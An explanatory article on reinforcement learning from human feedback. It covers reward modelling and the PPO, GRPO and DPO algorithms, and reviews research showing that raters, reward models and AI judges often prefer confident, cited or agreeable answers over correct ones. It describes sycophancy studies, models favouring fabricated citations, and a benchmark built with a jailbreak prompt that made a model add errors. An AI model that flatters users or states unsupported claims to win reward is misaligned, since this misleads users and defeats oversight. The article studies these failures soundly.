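# Training language models on preferences so that supported answers beat fluent but unsupported ones

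## How does a choice between two answers become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through some version of it. A language model first learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, but that alone does not make it follow instructions or keep to the facts. For most questions, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually choose between two answers. RLHF turns many thousands of these choices into a numerical score, called the reward, and then adjusts the model until its answers score higher. However, a choice records which answer someone liked, and people can like an answer whose claims have no support.

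Take an invented case. A town council posts a notice: the Mill Lane footbridge closed on 3 March after an inspection found corrosion in two of its support cables, and repairs should take about eight weeks. A resident pastes the notice into a chatbot and asks why the bridge is closed and for how long. The model produces two answers. The first is polished:

> The Mill Lane footbridge closed on 3 March after an inspection found that years of exposure to winter road salt had corroded two of its support cables. Repairs should take only about eight weeks.

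The second is plain:

> It closed on 3 March. An inspection found corrosion in two support cables. Repairs should take about eight weeks.

A claim is supported if the given source confirms it or, where the user gave no source, if reliable evidence does. Every claim in the plain answer is supported, but the polished answer contains one unsupported claim, about salt, which the notice never mentions. That claim is a hallucination, meaning a claim stated as fact that is false or has no support.

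Faithfulness is agreement with the source text supplied with the question, while factuality is agreement with the facts about the world. If an engineer later confirms that road salt corroded the cables, the polished answer will be factual but still unfaithful to the notice, so its claim about salt will still be a hallucination. If the council misprinted the date, both answers are faithful to the notice on that point but factually wrong.

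A constraint is a condition an answer must meet however well it reads. Some constraints are easy to test. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, which a few lines of code can check. Checking whether a council notice supports a remark about salt takes some reading. If support is a constraint, the plain, supported answer wins even if the unsupported one is better written. But the standard form of RLHF treats support as one merit among several, so the polished answer may well win.

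The method began with video clips rather than text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a scoring formula.

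*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the small model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the requests customers were sending to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. Raters preferred a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

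The rater's job changed as preference training moved from robot movements to text. A rater can see whether a robot lands a backflip by watching the clip. To judge whether a summary is accurate, the rater also has to read the original post. For an open question about the world, the rater may have nothing on the screen to check the answer against.

### Collecting the choices

InstructGPT is still a good guide to the steps. Contractors first wrote answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate answers like these. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting model.

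Next the developers give the starting model new prompts and draw several answers to each. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Each pair, labeled with the answer the rater ranked higher, is a preference pair. Lambert stresses that the answers should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and judgments about one model's answers carry over poorly to another's.

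InstructGPT's raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7, answered some yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the answers from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues list "hallucination" among the yes-or-no labels, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. If a rater ticks the hallucination box for the polished answer about the bridge but still ranks it first, the reward model is trained to score it above the others. Many forms also let raters record how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss.

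How a rater judges the bridge pair depends a good deal on the instructions, which the InstructGPT project changed between training and evaluation. Raters labelling the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the team reversed the order and put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The excerpts of instructions in the paper come from the final evaluations, so their order of priorities is the reverse of the one used to train the reward model.

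Under those evaluation rules the plain answer should win. The rules' examples of truthful behaviour include sticking to the input on tasks like summarization and not making up details, which the polished answer fails to do when it mentions salt. The rules allow an exception when one answer is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the question is about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. But it would be hard to argue that the polished answer is *much* more helpful. Under the training priority, the same rater could reasonably rank the polished answer first, because it seems to answer the "why" more fully and reads better.

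Ouyang and colleagues did not put truthfulness first in training because they would have had to decide when the model should refuse, with the risk that it would learn to refuse harmless requests too. They left that problem to future work. Raters still had to consider truthfulness when labeling the training data, and InstructGPT invented details less often than GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. The order of priorities matters for pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other is more truthful.

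The earlier summarization project similarly ranked other qualities above accuracy. Its instructions for comparing summaries listed six qualities, beginning with "essence", then clarity, then accuracy, and told raters to give more weight to those nearer the top. Stiennon and colleagues give an example of this trade-off, in which a woman had written about her anxiety before shopping for a wedding dress. One summary reported that she had doubts about trying dresses on, which she had not said; the other was entirely accurate but left out most of her troubles. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. The team picked this pair by hand from ten on which raters had disagreed, so it can't show how often raters prefer a less accurate summary. The team also had a much stricter seven-point accuracy scale, on which a summary with any detail missing from the original post, however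 small, could score at most 5. They used this scale to assess the finished models, but not in the reward.

### The reward model, and where 0.5 comes from

A model produces far too many answers during training for people to judge them all, so a second model, called the reward model, scores them instead. To build it, developers take a copy of the starting model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to predict the raters' choices. We write r(A) for the number it gives to answer A.

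To get from numbers to choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. In it, the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the two answers have equal rewards, the probability that A is preferred is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's reward rises further above the other's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

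Training then minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the reward model predicted the labels. For one preference pair it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is near zero when the reward model puts the chosen answer far ahead, and large when it puts the rejected one far ahead.

Now suppose that 62% of raters pick the polished answer about the bridge. (The figure is as invented as the bridge.) Let d be its reward minus the plain answer's. The average loss over all the raters is

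−0.62 log σ(d) − 0.38 log σ(−d)

and it is smallest where σ(d) = 0.62, which means d = ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.49. The polished answer ends up with a reward about 0.5 higher. If the reward model rates the two answers equally, the average loss is 0.693; at a gap of 0.49 it is 0.664; at a gap of 2 it has risen to 0.887, because the model is now badly wrong about the 38%. Training therefore pushes the gap up to about 0.5 and leaves it there.

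Real datasets rarely have a hundred verdicts on one pair. A reward model instead trains on many thousands of different pairs, with about one verdict each. If polished answers with a stray detail beat plain ones 62% of the time across all those pairs, the model can learn a reward gap of 0.5 for that kind of difference. Such disagreement is common. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of raters they had not trained on with about 70% accuracy.

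The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would leave each prediction unchanged, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers. The preferred answer in a pair may still be bad, since it only has to be better than the other one.

The 0.5 also can't be broken down into separate reasons for the preference. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what a reward model has to compress into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, and even the effect of the interface on the rater. Some of the 62% presumably liked the smoother sentences. Others may have picked the polished answer because the detail about salt makes the explanation feel complete. In a similar made-up comparison on one of Lambert's slides, the answer "Paris"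 loses to a longer one that also says when the city became the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. A preference pair doesn't record the rater's reasons, so the unsupported detail can add to the reward of the answer that contains it.

Suppose everyone in the other 38% checked the notice and objected to the salt. Their objection only narrows the gap. To act as a constraint, it would have to make the polished answer lose every time, but in the Bradley–Terry model no finite difference in rewards gives an answer a zero probability of winning. Christiano and colleagues used a refinement that makes the minority count for slightly less. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when the right choice is obvious. With that allowance, the same 62% implies a gap of about 0.55, because the calculation attributes some of the dissent to carelessness.

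### Training the policy on the reward

The last step changes the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of policy. It answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers with higher scores. For InstructGPT this step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual goal compactly. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

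average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. For a single answer y, the charge comes to β times log(π(y) / π₀(y)), so an answer that has become more likely than it was at the start pays for the increase. The weight β sets the price.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy. When they halved the penalty's strength, β, from 0.10 to 0.05 with the same reward model and starting model, the final KL divergence rose from 3.8 to 19.0.

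InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. With that value, making the polished answer ten times as likely as it was at the start adds a penalty of 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05, compared with a reward advantage of 0.5. The penalty also depends only on distance from the starting model, not on whether an answer is supported. If the starting model already tends to end its explanations with a plausible cause, the trained model can keep doing so without penalty.

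Three algorithms are used for most of this training. Both OpenAI text projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers from the policy, scores them, and compares each score with the prediction of another network, the value function. Answers that score higher than predicted become more likely. A large change based on one batch can ruin a policy, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, in one update. With this limit, called clipping, the average score on seven simulated robot tasks was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Without any such limit, the average was −0.39.

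Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. The Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematics problems and later used it on a general-purpose model, as described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For each prompt, the policy produces a group of answers (64 in the mathematics work). The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The main attraction is that GRPO saves memory, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because developers no longer have to hold another large network alongside the policy.

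The division also removes the scale of the reward differences. If half the answers in a group are like the polished one, half are like the plain one, and nothing else affects their rewards, the polished answers end up at +1 and the plain ones at −1, whether the original gap was 0.5 or 5.

DPO, direct preference optimization, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the goal above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total comes to 1. Turn that around, and the reward of an answer equals β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Put the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and the result is

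loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

which a developer can minimise directly on preference pairs, with no sampling during training. The update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. For the bridge pair the arithmetic is the same as before. The loss is smallest when the difference inside the brackets is 0.49, so the preference for the polished answer goes straight into the policy.

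### When the rater is a model

This mathematics doesn't require a human rater, and developers now often use an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. In an early version of this approach, which Rafailov and colleagues mention, people wrote only a rubric and a language model did the labelling.

Human preference data is expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs roughly $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks and much of the early data unusable. As of 2026, no open model's developers had fully released its human preference data along with the methods behind it, so a new team can't simply reuse existing data. Many teams therefore use AI judges or ready-made reward models instead of human raters. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in large companies' newest models is unknown.

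A developer who uses an AI judge still has to decide what the judge should look for. The developer can tell it to check each claim against the council's notice first, or ask only which answer is more helpful. The labels then go into the same loss, so if the judge picks the polished answer in 62 of every 100 such pairs, the reward model learns the same gap of 0.49.

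## Do human raters notice unsupported claims?

Researchers have studied how human raters judge answers with the same kind of flaw as the polished answer about the bridge. Raters usually mark an error down when they notice it, but they often don't notice it.

Raters can miss an unsupported claim because they never check it, or because they trust a confident tone instead of checking. Some raters also have no settled preference between the supported and unsupported answers and would choose differently on another day. More time and access to a source would help raters who skipped the check, but would do little for those with no settled preference.

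### How little a factual error costs

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much an overall score reflects the errors in an answer. They collected 900 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A separate group marked whether each answer contained each of ten kinds of error. These included factual errors and "inconsistency", which means misstating something in the request and so corresponds to unfaithfulness.

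The team then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the overall score from the errors and drops error types that add too little to the prediction. Each remaining weight is the expected drop in score, in points, for that error. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered the score, but by much less. The four types that dropped out were also the rarest.

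The regression can't show whether the scorers missed the factual errors or noticed them and cared little. It also counts only the errors that the second group of crowdworkers caught, so its results depend a good deal on how many that group missed.

### Claims that nobody checks

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 further answers and themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. In answers written in the models' ordinary style, crowdworkers reported factual errors 4.3% of the time, while the researchers found them 20.3% of the time. The figures for inconsistency were 5.0% and 15.2%.

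The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median earnings across the project were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. In that time a crowdworker read the request, which could include a whole news article, read both answers, and looked for seven kinds of error.

Checking is easier when the source is on the page, as in the bridge example. But people who judge summaries against a source still let errors through, partly because most of a summary is usually right. Under a strict rule, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply that rule or something closer to an average. The polished bridge answer makes four claims: the closing date, the inspection's finding, the salt and the repair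 time. Each claim scores 1 if the notice supports it and 0 if it doesn't. The answer fails under the strict rule, which takes the lowest score, 0, but its average of 0.75 looks like a pass.

Most datasets of this kind record only one human verdict per summary, so Zhang and colleagues had five AI judges label every sentence. They then compared the human verdicts with the lowest and the average of those labels. The average matched the human verdicts better for all five judges in two of the four datasets, and for three of the five in the other two.

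A noisy judge alone could produce this pattern, since one false alarm sharply reduces the minimum score but barely changes the average. The team checked 492 sentences by hand and concluded that all five judges were accurate enough to rule out this explanation. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful to the source.

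Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found a similar problem in chatbot answers to medical questions, mostly about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Their first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical jobs, and AI researchers. The students and researchers had to find at least one source to guide them. Each annotator rated an answer as a whole and then went through it section by section. All the annotators agreed that 1,741 sections contained a factual claim to check, but they all agreed on an error in only six.

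GPT-5, acting as an AI judge, then searched the same answers for errors. Adjudicators reviewed the sections where annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Some were medical experts, who drew on their training, and others were fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence. When the experts' verdicts were used to complete the labels, an individual annotator had caught 21% of the errors and GPT-5 had caught 71%. With the fact-checkers' verdicts, the figures were 20% and 80%. GPT-5 had an advantage, because many errors were counted only after it pointed them out.

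The 20% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of errors that such annotators catch in general. The 834 adjudicated sections came almost entirely from disagreements, and 389 were included only because GPT-5 had objected to something the annotators had passed, so the sample was bound to contain many misses. The adjudicators also read the objections before deciding, so a persuasive but mistaken objection may have swayed some of them. When two medical experts saw the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Errors that the annotators and GPT-5 all overlooked mostly never reached an adjudicator, and leaving them out raises the figure.

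RLHF raters judge whole answers, so the ratings of whole answers matter more for preference training. Those ratings were only loosely related to errors, with a correlation of −0.39 between an answer's accuracy rating and the share of its sections that contained an error. When an answer had one or two sections and every section contained an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

### Confident wording, citations and agreement

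Hosking and colleagues also varied the style of their 1,500 answers by instructing the model, in one case, to be cautious and uncertain and, in another, to be authoritative and persuasive. The crowdworkers saw only the answers, not the instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: authors |
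|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Be assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

As the tone became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors while the authors found more. The crowdworkers reported errors at a little over half the authors' rate in cautious answers, and at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. The authors' figures come from only about 60 answers per style, because they split 300 checks across five styles, two of which varied the complexity of the language instead of the tone. They also concede that they were not strictly unbiased. The answers date from 2023, and the models included Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, which are now several generations old, so the percentages could be quite different for today's answers.

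Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may just seem more assertive. At a given level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. But the models differed in too many other ways to attribute this to RLHF.

The hidden instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment that avoids this problem by rewording the same chains of reasoning in different tones. Confident wording cut participants' odds of noticing an error by about 39%. Their agreement with the reasoning and their trust in it hardly changed, so a confident tone can apparently make errors harder to notice without making people feel more convinced.

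Citations may mislead raters in a similar way, because a citation looks like support whether or not the linked page backs the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people put questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. For about 800 conversations, an AI pipeline classified each cited page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim next to it. The team then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. Irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as large a gain in preference as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

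Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Voters may have been responding to something else that comes with citations, such as longer answers, which they also tended to prefer. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that voters were checking the sources.

Raters can also be persuaded by a well-argued mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. For each misconception, they compared a correct answer that explained the mistake with a sycophantic one that agreed with the user. To make each sycophantic answer convincing, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

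Five crowdworkers judged each pair of answers without internet access. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic answers did not flatter them. When they chose those answers, they were presumably persuaded by the argument, which they had no way to check. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

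### Choices that do not hold still

In a choice-blindness experiment, the experimenter secretly swaps the thing a person chose for the thing they rejected to see whether they notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with 50 online raters, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of each rater's choices, the next page showed only the rejected answer, told the rater they had selected it, and asked why. Raters did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One rater had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in called Lucifer himself a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

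In ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers, and the label records the rater's first click, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Some raters also noticed more than they reported. In all, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications described the answer the rater had originally picked. Wu replies, correctly, that silent awareness makes no difference to training, since a rater who notices a swap and doesn't object leaves the same label. But the first click is still genuine. The experiment is better evidence about explanations. Many raters could defend either answer, even one with an obvious mistake, so a written justification is weak evidence that the rater checked anything.

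Wu's raters agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, another sign that these were close calls. A developer might not notice labels this unreliable, either. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels and trained a small reward model on the altered dataset, the model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

A more direct test of whether someone has a settled preference is to ask them the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeats in two datasets of human ratings. In one, PRISM, the same person scored a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no real opinion but gives one because they were asked for it. Across 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM, a rater's two scores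 differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, which people put together on the spot from whatever stands out. They also found that less consistent raters tended to judge requests less harmful, so averaging the ratings doesn't cancel out the inconsistency. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

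Carelessness could explain much of this inconsistency, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that it persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and the subject. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

Neither dataset tests whether raters notice unsupported claims. The question of whether the council's notice mentions salt has a definite answer, and a rater who gets it wrong has failed to check. But many people will have no settled view on how much one unsupported detail should count against smoother prose, and they have to decide this when they give a single overall preference.

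### What raters do penalise

Raters do much better with errors that are easy to see. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, agreement between crowdworkers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors. To check attention, the team inserted answers to different requests, and raters scored these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. Raters also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. A bad first impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts.

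Looking for errors also changes the overall score. Crowdworkers who marked errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. When Cecil and Freedman's annotators did mark an error, they were usually right. Their marks matched the labels that included the medical experts' verdicts 87% of the time, and the fact-checkers' version 75% of the time.

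Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 qualities, then estimated how much each quality affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer if it was more truthful, sounded more authoritative, or matched the user's beliefs. No single quality changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

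Matching the user's beliefs isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this by having an AI judge assess both the user's claim and how far each answer went along with it. In the same Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a lead of 10.6 points. The lead was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The lead was often largest where the user was right.

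The datasets differed most where the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, the more agreeable answer trailed by 7.7 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' role may explain part of the difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may vote for the answer they like, whereas Community Alignment was created to study people's values, so its annotators may have judged with those values in mind.

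## Do reward models and AI judges favour style too, and can that be corrected?

Reward models and AI judges also favour style over substance, in some respects more than people do. Developers can weaken a preference for length or formatting once they know about it. But the corrected models are hardly any better at recognising false claims, and a policy trained on a corrected reward may develop a different unwanted behaviour.

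Any feature that helps a reward model predict raters' choices lowers its training loss. Length and formatting are easy to detect, but finding an unsupported claim takes knowledge or a careful comparison with the source. Raters miss many unsupported claims, so their labels only weakly reflect whether claims are supported. If raters choose longer answers slightly more often, the model can predict their choices better by using length as a stand-in for quality.

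Ordinary preference data contain many of these stand-ins. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that raters chose the longer answer 56–63% of the time across public datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. If a reward model could use only the presence of a list to predict these choices, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the answer with the list an advantage of ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64, more than the 0.49 for the polished answer about the bridge. Some of the answers with lists no doubt also had better content, but the labels don't show whether raters preferred the list or the content.

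In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

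### How far models depart from people

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. To isolate each feature, they built counterfactual pairs, in which two answers differ mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both answers contained any incidental changes from rewriting.

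They measure skew, the share of pairs in which the model favours the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority of three human raters. High skew isn't a fault in itself, because people may like the feature too. For instance, models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly agreed, and the reward models' miscalibration for lists was only about 15%.

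Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to favour it (+0.36). The AI judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

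The human judgments covered only 100 pairs per feature. They also reflect what people prefer, so a reward model that matched them perfectly would share people's bias towards a confident tone.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. On maths problems, they compared a wrong answer with concise and verbose versions of a correct one. The oldest model did better when the correct answer was verbose, but several newer ones did worse, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

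The models were more consistent in preferring confident answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Putting the same words before a correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, it still favoured the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

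### Tests that set style against correctness

RM-Bench tests whether reward models still prefer a correct answer when its style is plainer than the incorrect one's. For the chat questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct answer, then used a jailbreak prompt to make the model add factual errors to that answer. Human annotators checked both versions. The benchmark also covers code, maths and safety. GPT-4o then produced every answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

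Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the richer style in the three Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in the three Normal ones, and the plainer style in the three Hard ones. Concise correct chat answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words), and the wrong answers they are compared with in the Hard comparisons average more than 400.

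Of nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024, the best overall scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Guessing would score 50%. The Hard test in effect puts correctness before every other quality. Some people might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence, so failing on Hard doesn't always mean that a reward model disagrees with human preferences.

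*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which has separate subsets for confident wording and appeals to authority. The team started from pairs of answers with human preference labels and had a language model rewrite both answers while keeping their content. In the 351 assertiveness pairs, the worse answer gained confident wording and the better one lost it. In the 380 authority pairs, the worse answer gained citations or references to authorities. The test measures how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts become wrong after the rewriting.

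| Judge or reward model | Correct verdicts lost to assertiveness (%) | Correct verdicts lost to authority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 6.3 | 3.6 |

The two reward models in the table were both about 83% accurate on the unaltered pairs, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference between them. The rates may be too low for strong judges, because Zhou and colleagues discarded any pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the human label after the rewriting. This removed pairs whose quality had changed, but also pairs whose new wording misled Gemini.

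Newer judges did worse when Yin, Wu and colleagues added invented citations to wrong answers about common misconceptions and left the correct answers plain (*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Google's Gemma 4 26B only 51.0%. These figures include mistakes the judges would have made without the citations. On questions from the same source, all three judges scored above 92% when the wrong answers were worded confidently and the correct ones hesitantly. Citations therefore seem to mislead these judges much more than tone does. Human voters also favoured answers with irrelevant citations.

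Adding a warning about citations to the judge's prompt raised the three scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. Prompting the judge to review its verdict afterwards helped less. In typical failures, the judge identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still described its verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

### Adjusting scores for length

A standard reward model takes no instructions, so developers have to adjust its scores, training data or internal workings. Some leaderboards also adjust their results for style. AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare models' answers, has a length-controlled win rate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the win rate after correcting GPT-4's verdicts for length. In 2024, Chatbot Arena added a similar control for length and Markdown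 formatting. Both leaderboards use regression to estimate how much style affects the verdicts, then calculate the result for answers of equal style. This ranks finished models more fairly but doesn't change the reward used to train them.

Developers can apply the same idea to the reward. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for every character. But Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises with length for short answers, levels off for longer ones and sometimes falls for very long ones. A more flexible method uses locally weighted regression to estimate how much reward goes with each length, then subtracts that amount.

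Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried this regression on FsfairX, an open reward model. The correction turned the model's preference for long answers into a preference for short ones. Its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on RM-Bench Hard but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on Easy.

### Changing the training pairs

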